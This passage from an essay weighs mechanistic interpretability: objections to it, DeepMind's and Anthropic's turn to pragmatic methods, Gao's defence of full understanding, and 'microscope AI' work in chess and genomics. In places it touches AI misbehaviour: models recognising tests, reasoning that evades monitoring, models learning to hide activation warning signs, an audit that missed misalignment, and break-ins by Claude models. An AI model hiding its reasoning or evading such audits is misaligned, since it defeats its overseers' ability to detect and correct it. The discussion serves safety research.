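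This seriously weakens the idea that decomposing a model into readable features makes every later task easier. But it is not much of an argument against looking inside models, because an ordinary probe also reads the model's activations, though it doesn't explain them. A probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, whereas a sparse autoencoder can find features nobody thought to look for. Google DeepMind still considers autoencoders powerful for this kind of discovery, but when researchers already know what they want to study, it recommends building a dataset instead.

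### The complexity objection

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott raised a more basic objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that large models are complex systems, like weather or brains, whose behaviour comes from many interacting parts. An explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out most of what a model with billions of parameters has learned, and some of the omissions might matter. They recommend working from the top down, by studying and controlling patterns of activity across the whole network without trying to explain each neuron.

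The objection is strong against Olah's first outcome but much weaker against the others. Lindsey's team found a useful direction in Sonnet 4.5's activations without fully understanding the model, an approach that resembles the top-down work Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. Olah's plan also relied on descriptions of larger structures, with small circuits only as their foundation. It is still unclear whether such descriptions can be reliable enough for safety, and nobody has yet built one for a large model that would let an auditor ignore what it leaves out.

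### Two changes of plan

By late 2025, some leading researchers had stopped aiming to understand models fully. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had once hoped for this. Wiblin, introducing an interview with him that September, wrote that the most ambitious vision was "probably dead". In *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He saw no realistic route to the robust guarantees some people wanted.

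In December 2025, his team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Projects now start with a problem that matters for safety and a proxy task, a measurable test on current models that should track progress on that problem. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or probes, and develop new ones only when those fail. The team aims to limit open-ended exploration to two weeks before looking for a task that could validate its findings.

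Google DeepMind's team particularly values work that would be useful within two to five years, partly because it thinks AGI could plausibly arrive by then. Another of its reasons is that models now behave in ways that earlier models did not and that are worth investigating directly, such as recognising when they are being tested.

The team's other reasons concern feasibility, and more time would not necessarily remove them. Sparse autoencoders leave a significant error that "shows no signs of going away". When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts compensate, so the experiment understates what the disabled part was doing. Models also increasingly work through long chains of reasoning and use tools, which makes the algorithm to be explained much larger than a single pass through the network. The team doesn't rule out success with more time and investment, but it considers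 reverse-engineering one bet among several.

Anthropic, where Olah had hoped to carry out the ambitious programme, has since moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) says that the team had historically focused mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year, it has shifted substantially towards work it expects to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has also taken up research that describes models' thinking at different levels of abstraction.

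Lindsey's first reasons are about urgency. Researchers need to explain misbehaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will shape later models. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful, since models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also cites the incident investigations, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

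The two kinds of reason have different implications. If Cammarata is right that neurons are already readable, some of the feasibility reasons weaken, especially those about sparse autoencoders, but the urgent work remains just as urgent. Someone who expects AGI to take 30 years could accept everything Google DeepMind says about current methods and still think the long programme is worth pursuing.

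### The defence of the ambitious goal

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, makes that case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking only for himself. He compares pragmatic work to fixing a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once. He also argues that knowledge of why a safety method works is more likely to carry over to future systems, or at least to help researchers see in advance that the method will fail.

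The second argument seems stronger. Developers can find a steering vector that works on Sonnet 4.5 without learning when it will stop working. One commenter on Gao's essay adds that pragmatic methods may undermine themselves, because training a model against a warning sign in its activations rewards it for hiding the sign. A deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause instead.

Gao also disputes that the ambitious work lacks measurable progress. In 2022 researchers traced how a small language model predicts which person in a sentence receives something. Their circuit contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, for a total of more than 1,500 channels. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They check such a circuit by fixing every part of the model outside it at that part's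 average activity over the training data, then seeing whether the model still shows the behaviour.

They get these results by training new models with far fewer connections, so they have not simplified the original circuit. Gao thinks they could extend the techniques to existing models, but this is a guess. He also acknowledges that every current technique scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests of understanding anyone has devised. His next big target is an interpretable GPT-1, a language model from 2018, which would still leave a very long way to go.

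Another commenter doubts that the goal makes sense, because no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind. Looking up the relevant part for each question wouldn't fully solve this, since the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates their answer. The commenter also asks why the goal should be called ambitious if it is only to get more reliable answers than other methods give. They still want the work to continue, partly because it is more likely to apply to very different future systems.

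Others object to the demand that research have a planned payoff. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before developing them. This is a fair defence of basic science, but it applies equally well to almost any basic science. The ambitious programme has also never had the workforce Olah imagined. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on it, compared with the 1,000 auditors he suggested for important networks. Its slow progress is therefore somewhat weaker evidence against the approach.

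### Amodei's target for 2027

In 2025 Amodei said Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He also said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming, within five to ten years, a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, a kind of "MRI for AI". He worried that this might be too late, because extremely capable systems could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

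With 2027 less than a month away, the goal looks very unlikely to be met on time. Anthropic's pre-release audit of Mythos 5 missed the most serious misalignment the company has since reported in the model, and interpretability added only weak evidence afterwards. It is also hard to see how anyone could demonstrate success, since "most" depends on the total number of problems in a model, including those nobody has found. Researchers could use auditing games to make an estimate, but only if the flaws they plant resemble those that training produces by accident. Amodei's longer bet runs until some time between 2030 and 2035.

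## Microscope AI: learning from a model by looking inside it

Olah's most hopeful outcome went beyond safety to learning from the models themselves. A model trained on enough data may pick up patterns that nobody has noticed, and people who could read the model might learn them too. So far, researchers have used this approach to teach grandmasters some chess ideas and to find a few leads in biology that have not yet been tested in the laboratory.

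### The proposal

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes the basic procedure. Developers train a model to predict some data, inspect it to find out what it has learned, and use that knowledge to decide what to do. Unlike an agent, the model takes no actions in the world.

A microscope also differs from an oracle, a system that people use for its answers. Olah's example was Google Translate, which people use as an oracle when they type in a sentence and get back a translation. A microscope would instead be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge that Google Translate has implicitly acquired.

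In the comments on the post, Gurkenglas argued that an oracle needs some incentive to give useful answers, while microscopes "cannot help but understand". Olah said this matched his own reasoning. Another commenter, Ofer, objected that developers also have to train a microscope on something, such as predicting the next word, so the difference is in how people use the model afterwards. That seems right, and it means a microscope can be no safer than the training that produced it.

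Hubinger added a safeguard in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would use interpretability tools to check that the model was only predicting, and stop if they found it optimising, meaning searching for ways to achieve some goal. He admitted that prediction and optimisation may be hard to separate. A model that can predict the best action for somebody in a given situation probably has to search for that action.

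In a comment on the 2019 post, Olah credited Cammarata with coining the term "microscope AI" and said the thinking of Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea. Carter and Nielsen had written an essay about using AI to extend human thought.

### How much Olah claimed

Olah thought the AI safety community had accepted too readily that it had to build agents. But he mostly agreed with the writer Gwern, who argued that agents would outcompete systems that only provide information. According to Hubinger, Olah considered microscopes unlikely to be competitive and was mostly betting on the other benefits of interpretability, such as auditing. He still had some hope that machine learning researchers might turn away from agents. Hubinger added that a group of developers with a strong lead over its rivals might be able to keep using microscopes for quite some time.

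In 2021, Olah told 80,000 Hours that microscope AI would be harder to achieve than an agent or an oracle and "probably less competitive in some sense", but he found the idea "really beautiful". He thought it would be sad if AI was safe and people were happy but no longer understood the world. He said he had already learned many things from models, including "silly things" such as how to classify dogs.

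The spread of agents since then is therefore roughly what he expected. The more interesting test is whether people can learn anything new from a model.

### Thoughts people cannot think

One worry is that a superhuman model's concepts might be beyond human understanding. Olah answered with an argument from the designer Bret Victor. The mathematician Richard Hamming had suggested that there may be thoughts our brains can't think, just as there are sounds we can't hear. Victor replied that people built tools to deal with those sounds, such as a microphone connected to an oscilloscope, which turns ultrasound into a visible line on a screen. Olah hoped interpretability could do the same for unfamiliar thoughts, and that the models themselves might teach people the abstractions they need.

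Wiblin suggested that this could be very laborious, and Olah agreed that it might be. In 2019, a commenter had asked Olah about AlphaGo Zero, a Go program much stronger than any person. Olah guessed that it had abstractions human players lacked, and hoped that people could understand them with effort. He expected this to take more effort as models became more alien.

The oscilloscope analogy is encouraging but limited. An oscilloscope works because a screen can show the shape of a sound wave. Nobody knows whether a superhuman model's concepts can be put into a form that a person can understand, so researchers will have to try it to find out.

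Chess is a good place to try this, because programs have been superhuman for decades and people have studied the game for centuries. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play, accuracy drops to 50–65%. This fits Olah's expectation that concepts become alien at high levels of skill, but it shows only that the deeper concepts are unfamiliar, not that people can't learn them.

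### Teaching grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people can learn from a model by looking inside it. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. The researchers first looked for signs that people could learn something from it. In one late layer, positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games.

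To find individual concepts, they used the search that AlphaZero runs before each move. They compared the network's activations along the line of play it chose, z⁺, with those along a line it rejected, z⁻, and looked for a vector v such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

A vector like this represents something the chosen line has more of. Reversing the inequality gives a vector for something AlphaZero was avoiding. The researchers kept v sparse, with few nonzero entries, to leave out irrelevant information. They didn't need to know in advance what any concept meant.

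Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts passed the researchers' two filters. The first kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and apply it to new ones, which eliminated 97.6%. The second removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's games did not explain them consistently better than human games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried a set of puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

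| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later. The grandmaster's score on that concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

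This is reasonable evidence that people can learn superhuman chess ideas, but the experiment was small. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if the concepts are independent, so the gain is less certain than they suggest. They also acknowledge that the training may simply have prompted players to look for stranger moves. A control group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped rule this out.

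The AlphaZero study is also only partly an example of microscope AI. The researchers looked inside the network to choose the lessons, but the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves, as players have learned from other chess programs for years. They never saw the vectors or received an explanation of the concepts, which the researchers themselves struggled to describe. Daniel Filan made a related point about Go in a later comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Strong programs had changed how people played, but as far as he knew, all the new knowledge had come from the programs' moves and evaluations rather than their internals. The AlphaZero study goes further, since the network's internals determined what the players studied.

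### Findings from scientific models

An example from biology is closer to the original proposal. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes work on Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it. Prima Mente had used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood, and Goodfire wanted to know how the model did this.

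Goodfire expected the classifier to rely on methylation, a chemical mark that earlier research had linked to Alzheimer's. The company trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and found that nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance. All nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments. Researchers already use fragment length to look for cancer, but Goodfire says nobody had systematically applied it to Alzheimer's.

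Goodfire then built a much simpler classifier from fragment lengths alone and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. The score used here, AUROC, is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen person without the disease, so guessing gives 0.5.

- Fragment length alone scored 0.78, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.95.
- Methylation alone scored 0.55, and a measure of which cells the DNA came from scored 0.54.
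- All three together scored 0.84.

This is how microscope AI is supposed to work, with people finding something unexpected in a model and turning it into a rule that works without the model. The finding may still be wrong. With only 25 people, the confidence intervals for fragment length and methylation overlap heavily. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease, and it has not tested the biology by experiment. It describes the method as a way to decide which hypotheses to test first, which seems a fair description of what the method has achieved.

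A microscope can reveal only what the model has learned. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examines Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells. The researchers extracted more than 100,000 features and matched 45–59% of them to known biology. But they found only 6.2% "regulatory specificity". When a protein that controls other genes was disturbed, the features mostly reflected the overall change in the cell rather than the particular genes it controls. These models seem to have learned much more about what cells look like than about what makes them change, and better interpretability tools would not fix that.

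A companion study, *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, traces how such features affect one another. It lists 1,142 relationships that appear across models and offers them as predictions for laboratory work. The list is useful, but nobody can say how much of it is new knowledge about cells until someone tests it.

### Competition from agents

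Even if people can extract knowledge from models, developers may still prefer agents. In 2020, Hubinger defended microscopes by arguing that human understanding might be enough where people make a small number of important decisions, such as in running a company or directing AI research. Keeping a person involved costs little in those cases, and customers might pay extra for it. He conceded that microscopes would not help with fine motor control, or with low-level decisions too numerous to hire people to make.

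By late 2026 microscopes existed mainly as tools for studying specialised scientific models:

- Goodfire sells a service that looks for biomarkers and hypotheses inside its customers' biological models.
- With the Mayo Clinic, Goodfire has used the internal representations of Evo 2, a model of DNA, to predict and explain the effects of genetic variants.
- *Central Dogma Transformer II* presents a model of gene regulation as an "AI microscope", designed so that researchers can inspect the mechanisms it has learned and test them in the laboratory.

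*Transformer models in genomics*, a November 2026 review, calls mechanistic work on such models promising but early. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* predicts that extracting insights from superhuman models will become one of the main ways of doing science. Goodfire sells that service, and the results so far don't justify that much confidence.

AI agents have moved faster. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 AI agents had searched a huge DNA database and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reported that the agents worked mostly on their own, but that the company's experts don't know what the system does. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported that the announcement soon proved controversial. Other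 agents have a stronger record. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that several "AI scientists" have produced findings that laboratories confirmed, although demonstrations of the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis are often still anecdotal.

Agents are ahead on laboratory confirmation, the standard that matters most here. A search by 950 agents also involves a vast number of small decisions, the kind of work Hubinger thought microscopes could not do. The break-ins by Claude models in 2026 have made Olah's worry about agents more concrete, but they have not led the major developers to build microscopes instead.

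### Speed and misuse

Extracting knowledge from a model may be too slow. AlphaZero appeared in 2017, but the first version of the study that taught its concepts to four grandmasters did not come out until 2023. Cammarata thinks researchers can now study neurons directly and run experiments "at agentic scale", with AI agents doing much of the work. That could greatly reduce the time and effort extraction takes. It would also rely on AI agents, which microscope AI was meant to replace, though an agent that only studies another model in a closed environment is probably less dangerous than one with internet access.

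People could also misuse what they learn from a model, for example to make something dangerous, even if the model itself never acts. Hubinger raised a version of this problem for STEM AI, a related proposal to train models only on science, engineering and mathematics. The resulting technology might make advanced AI easier to build without making it safer. He thought developers could reduce the risk by concentrating on applications that help with alignment, but was unsure how well this would work. Microscope AI has some advantage here, because people could also use it to study alignment itself.

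Olah accepted that interpretability could speed up AI development, a danger that Segerie later stressed in *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*. But he argued that if understanding models turns out to be a better way to design them than trial and error, AI will advance faster and developers will also know much more about what they are building. In 2019 he thought trial and error was still far ahead, and said he would be more cautious if interpretability were already accelerating progress.

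That answer is reasonable for knowledge about AI, where the same understanding can make a system both stronger and safer. It is much less convincing for knowledge about viruses, for example, because understanding how to make a virus more dangerous does not automatically provide a defence against it. Developers would need to restrict who can inspect a model with that kind of knowledge, just as they might restrict who can ask it questions.
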